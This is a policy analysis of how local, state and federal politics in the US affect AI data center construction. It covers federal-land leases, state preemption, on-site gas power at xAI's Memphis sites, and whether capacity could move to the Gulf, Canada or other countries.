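Texas is the most important case because so much of the pipeline is there. Data center requests to its grid operator are roughly thirty times those in New York, which is a small part of the market. Most of the Texas projects are probably speculative, but the state also has OpenAI's Abilene campus and a long record of approving large loads quickly. If developers could no longer build in Texas, they would lose the place where many displaced campuses would otherwise go.

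Texas is still open to new data centers, but its politics have changed. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, had urged outgoing Governor Greg Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions, according to Ruddock. The next regular session begins in January 2027, the month she takes office, so the case for a stopgap will be weaker by then. She could instead ask for a longer pause or strict rules. A law would have to pass both chambers, and before the election legislators were moving to limit city bans after San Marcos adopted one.

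Texas looks more likely to impose tougher terms on data centers than to freeze their construction. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which one advocacy group projects will cost Texas about $3.3 billion. As a U.S. senator, he won't vote on state taxes, but state legislators could take up the idea. Losing the exemption would make Texas campuses more expensive, but a company that badly needs compute might pay the tax rather than spend another year finding land elsewhere.

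Georgia may be at greater risk. Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms has called for a statewide pause, and Democrats have won control of the commission that regulates electric utilities. Georgia also leads GatherGov's list, with 45 places in a formal moratorium process. A bill introduced there would have barred local governments from permitting data centers until December 2028. In September, Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) named New Hampshire, Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Oklahoma. Kansas was still counting votes on November 5 but seemed about to elect a governor who wanted a moratorium.

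These states could easily act within the same few months, because their new governors won office in the same election and most state legislatures meet early in the year. Suppose Texas paused new permits for a year and held up 4 GW of campuses that would otherwise have gone ahead. The loss would be at most 4 gigawatt-years, and most of it would come in 2028 or later, because campuses that already had their permits would still open. Developers could make up part of the loss by building in Oklahoma or Georgia, but less of it if those states had paused too.

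## Federal land, override laws and on-site power

A developer that can't win over a county board, or find a friendlier one, may still be able to build. It can lease federal land, where local zoning often doesn't apply. It can ask a state legislature or Congress to override local rules (preemption). Or it can generate its own electricity, which avoids the wait for a grid connection and addresses part of the complaint about household bills. Of these, only on-site power has so far produced frontier compute on a large scale.

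### When local zoning doesn't apply

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law and gives Congress power over federal property. A city therefore can't enforce its zoning code against a federal agency that builds on federal land.

A private company that leases federal land has weaker protection. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), a case about a mining company in a national forest, the Supreme Court assumed that federal law displaced state land-use planning there but held that California could still require an environmental permit. A federal lease may therefore free a data center from a county rezoning vote but not from state air and water permits.

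*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, covers AI data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power. It directs the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites and the defense secretary to lease suitable land on military bases through competitive bidding.

The order is also meant to speed up federal reviews. Agencies must identify types of projects they can exempt from detailed environmental study. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies must presume that the aid doesn't trigger such a study. Projects can also enter FAST-41, a program that puts every federal agency involved on one public timetable.

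The order doesn't mention local zoning. It may speed up federal permits for a campus on private land, but the campus still needs the county's rezoning vote.

### The Energy Department's sites

The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, according to its nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026). In July 2025 the department picked four to offer first. Its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* said the department could choose partners by the end of that year. It did not announce partners for two of the four, Paducah and Savannah River, until July 2026. The fastest project is at a fifth site, Portsmouth in Ohio.

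| Site | Planned data center | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW | Site work began in 2026; first 800 MW expected in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | Department announced developers in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW | Department chose a company for lease negotiations in July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | No figure | Department requested proposals in September 2025 |
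| Idaho National Laboratory | No figure | Department requested proposals in September 2025 |

The dates for the last two sites come from Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). The first three sites total 12.8 GW, more than 60% of the total site power of the 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database. None of that capacity is running yet, and almost four-fifths of it depends on Portsmouth.

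SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, is developing the Portsmouth campus at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County. Latitude Media reported in the summer that work so far consisted of demolishing old buildings and preparing the ground for the first phase. In August OpenAI announced that it planned to lease most of the campus (Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). By late November, *Route 23, Ohio*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), described a 20-year lease with 8,024 MW under contract, opening in phases from 2028 through 2032. Cooling and other overhead probably account for most of the difference between that figure and 10 GW.

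Local government still has a role in the project because part of the campus is on private land, which doesn't share the federal land's protection from local rules. The developer applied for a state permit for the private land in May, according to *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026). The Permitting Council, which runs FAST-41, also describes the project as a federal site combined with nearby private land.

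SB Energy also wants the county to exempt its buildings from property tax. On November 18 the county commissioners approved a non-binding outline of a deal that negotiators had finalized at 1:30 that morning (Salley 2026). The outline (Pike County 2026) would exempt each building for 15 years. In exchange, the company would pay $1.5 billion if it completes all 17 buildings. It would owe $120 million of that by September 2029 even if no building were running. If the commissioners reject the final agreement, the campus will cost SB Energy more, but the company will keep its federal lease.

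State approval matters more at Paducah. NextEra Energy plans to build 2 GW of gas power and up to 2.6 GW of battery storage for the campus. Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power contract, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). In Idaho, the department told applicants to buy water rights on the open market, as Latitude Media reports, and residents have raised concerns about the aquifer.

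Energy Department land has practical advantages too. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* reports that many of the sites already have large power lines and are already environmentally damaged, so developers probably face fewer environmental obstacles. Building on public land managed by the Interior Department is harder because a company needs a right-of-way, which involves more environmental evaluation and gives opponents more chances to intervene. Residents and national environmental groups are already challenging one such plan in Nevada.

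Some communities near Energy Department sites may want the projects. Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman who lobbied for Paducah, says state and local officials strongly supported the project there. He has an interest in saying so, but a town that hosted a uranium plant for decades may well see a data center as a replacement employer. If so, Paducah is weak evidence that building on federal land can overcome local opposition.

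Federal sites are also slow substitutes for a campus that a county has refused. A developer has to wait for an agency to offer land and then win a competition for it. At Paducah, the department asked for offers in November 2025 and expects construction to finish in 2031. If a county refuses a campus in 2026, only the first phase at Portsmouth could plausibly provide capacity on federal land by 2028, and OpenAI has already leased most of the Portsmouth campus.

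Latitude Media warns that a future administration could take the land back. Since March 2026 the Interior Department has paid offshore wind developers about $2.7 billion to give up nine federal leases. The law behind the Energy Department's leases has no formula for compensating a company that loses one. The wind companies agreed to leave, though, and an AI company with a gigawatt of working chips would want far more money to do the same. The risk could still make lenders cautious about the later phases at Portsmouth, most of which will open after the next presidential election.

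### The disputed Navy site in San Diego

San Diego is a better test of federal immunity because the city objects. The Navy owns a campus of more than 70 acres there, used by its information warfare command, NAVWAR. Since 2021 the Navy has wanted a private partner to replace the outdated buildings in return for developing the rest of the land, according to Nieberg (2026), in *As Navy takes heat over San Diego data center pitch*. Early plans included housing.

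In October 2026 public records showed that developer Doug Manchester's firm had been talking to local energy utilities about a 400 MW data center on the NAVWAR site (Elmer, 2026, *Manchester Group Pitches Massive Data Center at NAVWAR Site*). Residents and local leaders objected that the data center would raise bills, strain the grid and take land meant for affordable housing. KOGO News' *Temporary Freeze On San Diego Data Centers* (2026) reports that Mayor Todd Gloria signed an order calling for a moratorium. On October 27 the city council unanimously approved a 45-day pause, which it can renew for another 20 months (Sitton, 2026, *City council unanimously pauses data center construction*).

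The pause probably won't stop the Navy project. According to an older news item on the redevelopment, carried by the property broker Lee & Associates, local zoning and height limits don't apply to the land. Elmer (2026), in *Trump Wants Data Centers on Federal Property Like NAVWAR Site*, describes City Hall as "near powerless" to stop a data center there.

Several other decisions could stop the project. The Navy and the developers say they haven't settled on a plan, and the Navy said earlier that it must complete an environmental impact statement and a formal decision before the redevelopment can begin. Its 2021 draft studied housing, so a data center would probably need new analysis, which opponents could challenge in court. The project also needs 400 MW of electricity, from either a utility or its own plant.

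Congress could restore the city's power to block the project. Four members of San Diego's delegation promised a bill to stop it (Horton, 2026, *San Diego congressional Democrats vow legislation to block NAVWAR data center*). Sara Jacobs, who represents part of the city, has a bill that would require local approval of any data center on the Navy's property (Elmer, 2026, *Congress could give San Diego more say over proposed data center*). President Trump could veto her bill, but its supporters could try to attach it to the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

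The Navy also plans a data center with its own energy supply at its air station in Lemoore, California. The data center's operator told SOFX, a military news site, that it would serve federal customers, so it may add little to the compute that frontier AI companies can use.

### How a state can override a city

Cities and counties get their zoning power from the state, and the state can limit it. San Marcos, Texas, may be one of the first places where a legislature overrides a data center ban. The city council refused to rezone land for one campus, and in June 2026 the city changed its zoning code so that data centers were no longer an eligible use. State senator Paul Bettencourt promised to challenge the ban (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*).

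The ban's opponents could find it difficult to win a lawsuit under existing law. Texas courts generally strike down an ordinance in a city like San Marcos only if the legislature has limited the city's power with "unmistakable clarity". A general preference for business growth wouldn't meet that standard, so opponents would have a stronger case under a new law.

Texas has overridden a local ban before. In November 2014 voters in Denton banned hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas, within the city. The legislature met in January, and by May it had passed a law that stopped cities from banning oil and gas drilling. Denton repealed its ban in June.

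The legislature will again meet in January. Governor Greg Abbott signed the override law in 2015, but Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for a moratorium and would probably veto a law that protects data centers from local bans. Overriding her veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

The effect of a state override would depend on how the legislature wrote it:

| What the law does | Refusal it removes | Refusals that remain |
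|---|---|---|
| Forbids bans and moratoriums | A citywide ban or freeze | The rezoning vote on each project |
| Requires cities to allow data centers on industrial land | The rezoning vote on that land | Rezoning votes on farmland and other land |
| Gives a state board the final decision | Every local zoning vote | The board's own decision |

None of these laws would provide electricity or water, or replace the state's environmental permits. The narrowest version might not help the San Marcos developer, because the council rejected its campus before the ban existed.

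A 2025 West Virginia law stops counties and cities from applying their own zoning and noise rules to large data centers that the state certifies, or to the small power grids that serve them. Opponents of a gas plant intended for a proposed data center in Tucker County couldn't rely on local zoning, so they fought the plant's state air permit. The law is too recent to judge by the data centers completed under it.

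Michigan has a milder override law for renewable energy. Since late 2024, developers of large solar and wind farms have been able to seek approval from the state utility commission if local rules are too restrictive. A similar process for data centers would move disputes to a single state agency. Refusals would then be less frequent but more damaging to a developer with several sites in the state.

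Overrides may also create new opponents. A resident who can't influence the county board has more reason to pressure the governor or the utility regulator. After the November elections, state politicians would take a serious risk by overriding local decisions on data centers.

### Whether Congress will override local vetoes

Congress could limit local zoning through its power over interstate commerce. It did this for cell towers in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which let towns keep control over where towers go but stopped them from banning mobile service. Towns must also decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons supported by substantial evidence. A similar law for data centers would make it harder for a council to refuse one just because residents dislike it.

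The president can't override local zoning alone, because an executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a county's zoning code on private land. Even the Trump administration has avoided asking for a general override. When Trump ordered advisers in December 2025 to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules, he told them to leave out data center infrastructure, except for generally applicable permitting reforms.

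Congress has not passed an override, and the midterms made one less likely. Democrats won both houses and will take control in January 2027, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. Besides Jacobs's bill, there is one introduced by Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, that would ban AI data centers on all federal land, NOTUS reports. Republican leaders may not want an override either. Voters worried about utility bills have confronted members of both parties, according to *House bill would shield consumers from energy costs tied to data centers* (Datoc and Green, 2026).

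An override would need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. That looks unlikely before 2029. A bill to speed up federal permits for power lines and pipelines has a better chance because it would also help renewable energy and factories. Trump can block most Democratic attempts to restrict federal sites, so those sites will probably stay available for at least the next two years.

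### What on-site power gets around

Behind-the-meter power comes from generators at the campus and doesn't pass through the public grid. A developer that uses it can open the campus before the utility has built new lines, and can answer residents who fear they will pay for those lines.

Some data centers with gas plants beside them will still rely on the grid. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), the new plants for Portsmouth, including 9.2 GW of gas, will connect to the local grid. The gas plant at Paducah will too. These campuses add new electricity supply, but they still depend on transmission lines and utility approval.

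A campus that leaves the grid also has to provide its own backup. If it has exactly enough turbines to meet its demand, one breakdown forces it to shut down some of its computers. The plan for Savannah River pairs a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of generation, though the project would also sell some of the power to the grid.

On-site power does nothing about a rezoning vote, and it gives residents a power plant to object to as well as a data center. The main new obstacle is usually the air permit. A simple gas turbine plant uses roughly 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so the nitrogen oxides from 1 GW running all year come to about:

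8.8 billion kWh × 9,000 Btu = 79 million million-Btu of gas

79 million × 0.033 pounds ≈ 1,300 tons a year

An emission rate of 0.033 pounds per million Btu is typical of a low-emission turbine. Equipment that removes most of the pollution from the exhaust could cut the total to around 300 tons. That would still exceed the 250-ton threshold for stricter permitting, which may be why Project Jupiter's developers planned two separate plants. More efficient plants that reuse waste heat emit less, but they take longer to build.

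A large plant also needs a gas pipeline. If the line crosses state borders, federal regulators can approve it and give the builder power to take land along the route, so a county can't easily stop it. But landowners and state agencies can delay it, as with Project Jupiter's pipeline. Noise is also a problem, because turbines that supply a campus run day and night, while backup generators run only for tests and outages.

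Turbine shortages limit how much on-site power can help nationally. If manufacturers have sold every turbine for the next three years, a company that buys one for its own campus may take it from a utility or another data center. The campus opens sooner, but the country gains less than the size of the campus suggests. The country gains the most when the campus uses equipment that nobody else wanted, such as small or second-hand turbines, which usually burn more gas per unit of electricity.

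### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI used on-site power to open faster than Memphis could supply it from the grid. In 2024 it put Colossus 1 in an empty appliance factory, so it didn't need the city council to rezone farmland or approve a new campus. The local utility could provide only part of the electricity at first. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that supplies the utility, approved a request for 150 MW in November 2024, after the first computers were already running.

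xAI filled the gap with gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs in spring 2025 and put their combined capacity at about 420 MW. They had no air permits. Local officials treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without one, while the center argued that the Clean Air Act required permits from the start. In June 2025 the civil rights group NAACP gave notice that it planned to sue.

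The Shelby County Health Department approved 15 turbines, with a capacity of 247 MW, in July 2025, when Colossus 1 had been operating for most of a year. Residents could object at the permit hearing, but the department was deciding on a power plant that had already been used to train AI models. In a rezoning vote, by contrast, a refusal stops the campus before it is built.

For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, xAI installed turbines at a former power plant just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi regulators let it run temporary turbines for up to a year without a permit, and neighbors complained about the noise. In March 2026 the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines there over residents' objections. Tennessee regulators had no authority over that decision, even though the power was for a data center in their state.

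On-site power is by far the most productive of the three routes, based on Epoch AI's estimate that Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW of computing power in late November. That figure is an upper limit on what on-site power has contributed there, since the campus can also use electricity from the grid. It also doesn't measure how much capacity on-site power has recovered after communities refused it, because xAI chose on-site power for speed and no community had first rejected Colossus 2 elsewhere.

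Few developers could copy the whole method, because it depended on a large empty factory, a nearby gas supply, immediately available turbines, and regulators who accepted the temporary exemption. A developer starting on farmland would still face the rezoning vote. Opponents of data centers elsewhere now often cite the turbines, so xAI's speed in Memphis may have made approval harder for other companies.

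### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The White House has also tried to weaken the objection over electricity bills while leaving local vetoes in place. In March 2026 several large technology companies signed its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the new power plants and lines their data centers need. According to *WATCH LIVE* (Rowe, 2026), Trump was preparing in July to announce that 23 governors had signed too.

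Data centers can raise household bills in two ways. A utility may spread the cost of new lines and substations across all its customers, or the extra demand may push up the price of electricity for everyone in the region. Companies can solve the first problem by paying for the equipment themselves. The second is harder to solve because enough new generation must open by the time the data center starts using power. A campus that opens in 2028 with a power plant due in 2030 could raise prices for two years, even if the plant opens on schedule.

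The Energy Department presents its projects as consistent with the pledge. At Paducah, NextEra plans slightly more gas generation than the campus needs, and the department says the surplus will help lower bills. The effect on bills will depend on the price of gas and on how Kentucky's regulator divides the costs.

The pledge is voluntary, so a county board can't make a company honor it, but a state regulator can write similar terms into the rates that data centers pay. The House bill that Datoc and Green describe would also protect consumers from data centers' energy costs. Binding rules like these would give a hesitant commissioner a better reason to approve a project than the pledge does.

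Even a fully enforced pledge would leave many objections unanswered. Paying for a substation would not reduce turbine noise or address the common complaint that projects are sited secretly, without disclosing which company is behind them.

The pledge doesn't seem to have reduced opposition so far. Cancellations rose in the third quarter, after the companies had signed, and in November the industry lost almost every local ballot measure. Opposition might have grown even faster without the pledge. Most of the promised power plants don't exist yet, so voters had no lower bills to consider.

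## Whether the Gulf and other countries can absorb the capacity

A company that can't find a site in the United States can look for one abroad, which would reduce computing power in the United States but not necessarily worldwide. The Persian Gulf gets the most attention because its governments control the utilities, have money to invest and can overrule local objections. But the largest Gulf campus had no computers running in mid-November 2026, and companies had planned most of the capacity due there before American refusals surged in 2026.

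### What a campus needs abroad

A foreign campus needs power, chips, security, data links and laws the company can accept. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives the building times below. They run from project approval to the first working chips.

| Requirement | Who controls it | How long it takes |
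|---|---|---|
| Power and a building | The host country's utilities and permitting agencies | About 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany |
| Advanced chips | The U.S. Commerce Department, for exports to the Gulf | About six months from the Gulf agreements of May 2025 to the first approvals for local companies |
| Security | The host government and the company, under conditions that Washington can attach to chip exports | No standard time |
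| Data links | Cable owners | Little time if existing cables have room; usually several years for a new undersea cable |
| Acceptable law | The host government | Months for a new regulation, often longer for an agreement between governments |

Since 2023 the United States has required a license to export its most advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Canada and most of Europe have generally been exempt, which makes them simpler destinations even where construction is slower.

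Data links are rarely an obstacle for training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can send in under three minutes. Serving users abroad depends more on reliable cables. In September 2025, damaged cables in the Red Sea slowed traffic between the Gulf, Asia and Europe.

A company also has to trust the host government, which gains jurisdiction over the chips. Saudi Arabia has tried to make its rules more predictable. In September 2026 its municipal affairs ministry adopted uniform national requirements for commercial data centers, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Developers there follow one published standard instead of dealing with a different county board at each site, as they do in the United States.

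### The UAE campus

During President Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, beginning with a 1 GW data center (U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025)). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. OpenAI will use the first phase, called Stargate UAE.

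Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 18, 2026, lists no operating capacity. It estimates that two buildings with 200 MW of IT power will be running by the start of December and the full 1 GW in January 2028. That forecast is shaky because its latest satellite image is from November 2025, before war reached the Gulf. For comparison, OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, already had 824 MW of IT power in late November.

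Chip licenses may limit the campus as much as construction does. Reports in 2025 put the UAE's allowance at up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Epoch AI says reported export agreements suggest that G42 or Oracle can acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year.

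Those numbers are small for a gigawatt campus. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's slightly older GB200 chips at Abilene draw just over 200 MW. At that power per chip, 35,000 chips would use about 70 MW, and filling the 1 GW first phase at 100,000 chips a year would take about five years. Newer chips each draw more power, so it would take somewhat less time. Still, opening the whole phase by January 2028 would probably require a bigger allowance for G42 and Oracle, or chips licensed to other American companies.

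The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, is a more direct threat. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also come under attack.

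Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans. The first phase would continue with added protection, but the other 4 GW would probably go to several sites around the country instead of one campus. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. Reuters couldn't establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take, and G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading the capacity across sites makes it harder to destroy, but each site needs its own power connection, and a very large training run would have to use links between them.

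Electricity could also become tight. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the campus at full size could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The government can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI, but the utilities still have to build the power plants and transmission lines.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Humain has announced far more capacity than Saudi Arabia has in operation. A press release carried as IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026) compiles the figures, including official ones for operating load:

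| Measure | Capacity |
|---|---|
| All Saudi data centers operating in early 2026 | 467 MW |
| National target for 2030 | 1.5 GW |
| Humain's goal for 2030 | 1.9 GW |
| Humain's pipeline for 2034 | 6.6 GW |

The 467 MW covers data centers of every kind, so the capacity available for frontier AI is smaller. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain has AI systems using AMD's chips that are serving customers inside and outside Saudi Arabia.

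The next steps for Saudi Arabia's Humain are modest. In October 2026 the company expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). That month it was still looking for a contractor to build a 100 MW data center in Riyadh, with an option to double it (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026).

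In November Humain signed loans worth up to $667 million with a state infrastructure fund. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), about $293 million would pay for chips for 25 MW of computing, and $373 million for substations and lines that could eventually serve 1 GW. Saudi Arabia generates enough electricity for its targets, but transformers take two to four years to arrive, so the grid spending is sensible but won't add much compute before 2028.

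Humain also needs outside money and customers. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and could have difficulty finding customers. Humain says its plans for more than 6 GW are on schedule despite the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah.

Rajit Nanda, who runs the Saudi developer DataVolt, expects the kingdom to become one of the world's largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026)). He has a commercial interest in this forecast, and even if he is right, most of that capacity would arrive years after the campuses that American communities refused in 2026 were due to open.

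### What a year's delay is worth

The Carnegie paper includes a financial model of the same data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. It doesn't forecast how much compute each country will get. It estimates where a large technology company would earn the most from a new 100 MW site filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, using this measure:

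life-cycle value = 12 years of after-tax cash flow + the site's remaining value, discounted at about 6% a year

In the model, an hour on one chip initially sells for $10, chips are busy 70% of the time, and the owner replaces them every four years. Revenue is the same in every country, but construction costs, electricity prices, taxes and opening dates differ. The model averages two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts on its own gas power.

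An American site is worth roughly $10 billion in this model. The authors then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change to the American site | Lost value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | About $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |

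Receiving $10 billion a year later at a 6% discount rate costs $10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06), or about $570 million. So the model's figure for the cost of delay mostly reflects the time value of money. A frontier company that fell behind its competitors for lack of compute could lose much more.

The UAE ranks first, with a value 3.5% above the second-placed United States, and Germany comes last. If American projects take a year longer, the United States falls to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. These rankings leave out the war, which was tested separately. If a short war adds six months to construction in the UAE, the country falls 1.7% below the United States. If the war adds a year, the gap grows to 7.8% and the UAE drops to sixth. Both cases also include higher building and insurance costs.

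Local moratoriums most often last 12 months. In the model, waiting out a one-year pause would cost a developer about 5.5% of an American site's value, which is better than building in the UAE during a long war but worse than building there during a short one. This comparison is rough, and it makes the UAE look better than it is, because a company that leaves a half-approved American site also has to negotiate land, power and chip licenses from the beginning.

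The model's timelines exclude early land permitting and planning, which is a large omission here because that is when American communities most often refuse a campus. Adding a year to every American project also describes local opposition poorly, since opposition may stop one campus and leave another untouched. A 100 MW site is no longer big enough for frontier training, and the model doesn't limit how many chips a country may import.

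The war cases may also be too mild. They assume annual war insurance costs of 0.5% or 1% of the capital invested, but the paper cites an estimate that war cover in the Gulf had risen to 5% of the amount insured. At that price, the assumed premiums would insure only a tenth or a fifth of the investment.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the Gulf can meet the world's needs even in peacetime. They want democracies to build more data centers together, so they have a reason to stress the Gulf's weaknesses, but the Gulf states together did generate only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States.

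### Moving the computing to where the power is

An October 2026 study, *Moving bits instead of watts*, is much more optimistic about building abroad. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate that 10–15% of the world's data center capacity would still lack a grid connection in 2030 even if countries expanded their local power systems. They calculate that choosing sites worldwide could bring more than 95% of that 10–15% online.

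Their computer model covers 149 countries and more than 240,000 high-voltage power lines. It chooses sites that minimize:

annual cost of building and running data centers + penalty × capacity left unconnected

Each site must have enough power, water, land and fiber, and investors must be able to expect a return. The model covers 36 combinations of data center growth and climate policy. Its penalty for leaving data centers unconnected pushes it to connect everything it physically can, so a high percentage connected shows that suitable places exist but is much weaker evidence that companies would choose them.

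Distance limits where some computing can move. In the model, 5% of computing stays local and a quarter of AI work can go anywhere. The rest must get a reply within 100 milliseconds. Processing takes 5 milliseconds and the round trip takes 0.012 milliseconds per kilometer, so the maximum distance is about 7,900 kilometers. Scandinavia is within that distance of Virginia, but Abu Dhabi is not. The limit is stricter than necessary for chatbots that take seconds to write an answer.

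Of the relocated capacity, 45–47% comes from the United States. Canada receives 47% of the total if demand grows slowly, but 29% if it grows fast, because the good sites fill up. The Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula are the other main destinations. Relocating cuts construction costs by 44–47% compared with building on-site power near existing hubs. That saving excludes servers and chips, which account for about 80% of capital spending on current data centers, according to a Bank of America estimate in the Carnegie paper.

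The study explicitly leaves out energy security and data security, and its model doesn't include export licenses or local consent as constraints. It excludes forests and protected areas from the land available for power plants, but a council can still vote down a site that passes that test. The study also doesn't consider whether a host government wants to give its electricity to foreign companies.

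That last omission matters in Canada. In 2025 Alberta's grid operator limited new large connections to a total of 1,200 MW through 2028, and British Columbia planned to offer AI and other data centers only 400 MW every two years. Those amounts could supply one or two large campuses, while the study assumes Canada can become the world's main destination for compute.

Qu and colleagues show that there is physical room for a large move abroad by 2030, but not that American refusals would cause one. Their study is about data centers waiting for power, whereas a campus that a county refuses may already have a power agreement, which its developer would give up by going abroad.

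### Opposition outside the United States

Developers who go abroad can face the same objections. In January 2025, the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation objected to Wonder Valley, a 7.5 GW data center park proposed in Alberta, citing water, treaty rights and a lack of consultation.

In the Netherlands, Meta won council approval for a huge data center in Zeewolde in December 2021. Opponents did well in local elections three months later, and Meta abandoned the project that summer. The national government then restricted the largest data centers to a few locations. In England, Buckinghamshire's council refused a data center in Iver. The national government overruled the council in 2025, and campaigners challenged the approval in court.

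Residents of Santiago, Chile, fought a Google data center over its water use during a drought. An environmental court partly reversed the project's permit in 2024, and Google said it would apply again with air cooling. Opposition changed the campus's design, as it did at Project Blue in Arizona.

Some foreign governments and grid operators have refused data centers without much public protest. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped new data center connections around Dublin for several years because data centers were using so much of the country's electricity. In December 2025 the Irish regulator cleared the way for new connections for data centers that provide their own generation or storage.

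Singapore is the clearest example of limits in one country pushing data centers into another. It paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 to save land and electricity, and much of the region's growth moved to Johor, just across the Malaysian border, where developers could still serve customers in Singapore. Johor later began refusing some applications too, partly over water and power. American companies have no neighbor as convenient for every type of computing, though Canada comes closest.

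These disputes have probably slowed the growth of frontier AI compute very little so far, because little of it was going to those countries. The European Union hosts less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing, according to the Carnegie paper. The disputes matter more as a limit on where developers can move in the future. Residents have little say in the Gulf, so a developer that builds there avoids a local vote but takes on the risk of war.

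Orbital data centers would not need local zoning approval, but they are still experimental and very unlikely to replace campuses due in 2028. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 in November 2025, while Stargate UAE's first phase should eventually have the equivalent of about two million H100s. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites. Its plan would need cheap launches, large radiators to shed heat, and chips that can survive radiation.

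### Whether American opposition causes moves abroad

Opposition from American communities doesn't explain every foreign campus. Workers were clearing land for Stargate UAE in June 2025, well before the surge in American refusals in 2026, and Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued at the time that AI companies were looking abroad because the United States was short of power.

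Gulf governments want industries that can outlast oil, and they can offer land, energy and capital together. Humain's November 2025 agreement with xAI covered $3 billion in equity as well as 500 MW of power. Regional funds were reportedly discussing a role in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A company may build in the Gulf partly to win investors there, even if it could easily get a site in Texas.

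Diplomacy made these projects possible. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. The deal could therefore help pay for American capacity, even if the Abu Dhabi campus competes with it.

The five refused American projects traced earlier also don't support the claim, since each has some kind of successor in the same state. The sample is too small to rule out moves abroad, but none of the evidence here connects a refused American campus to a foreign one. The unnamed American customer for Humain's 50 MW might have had trouble at home, but it might equally have wanted to serve users in the Middle East or found chips and power available there first.

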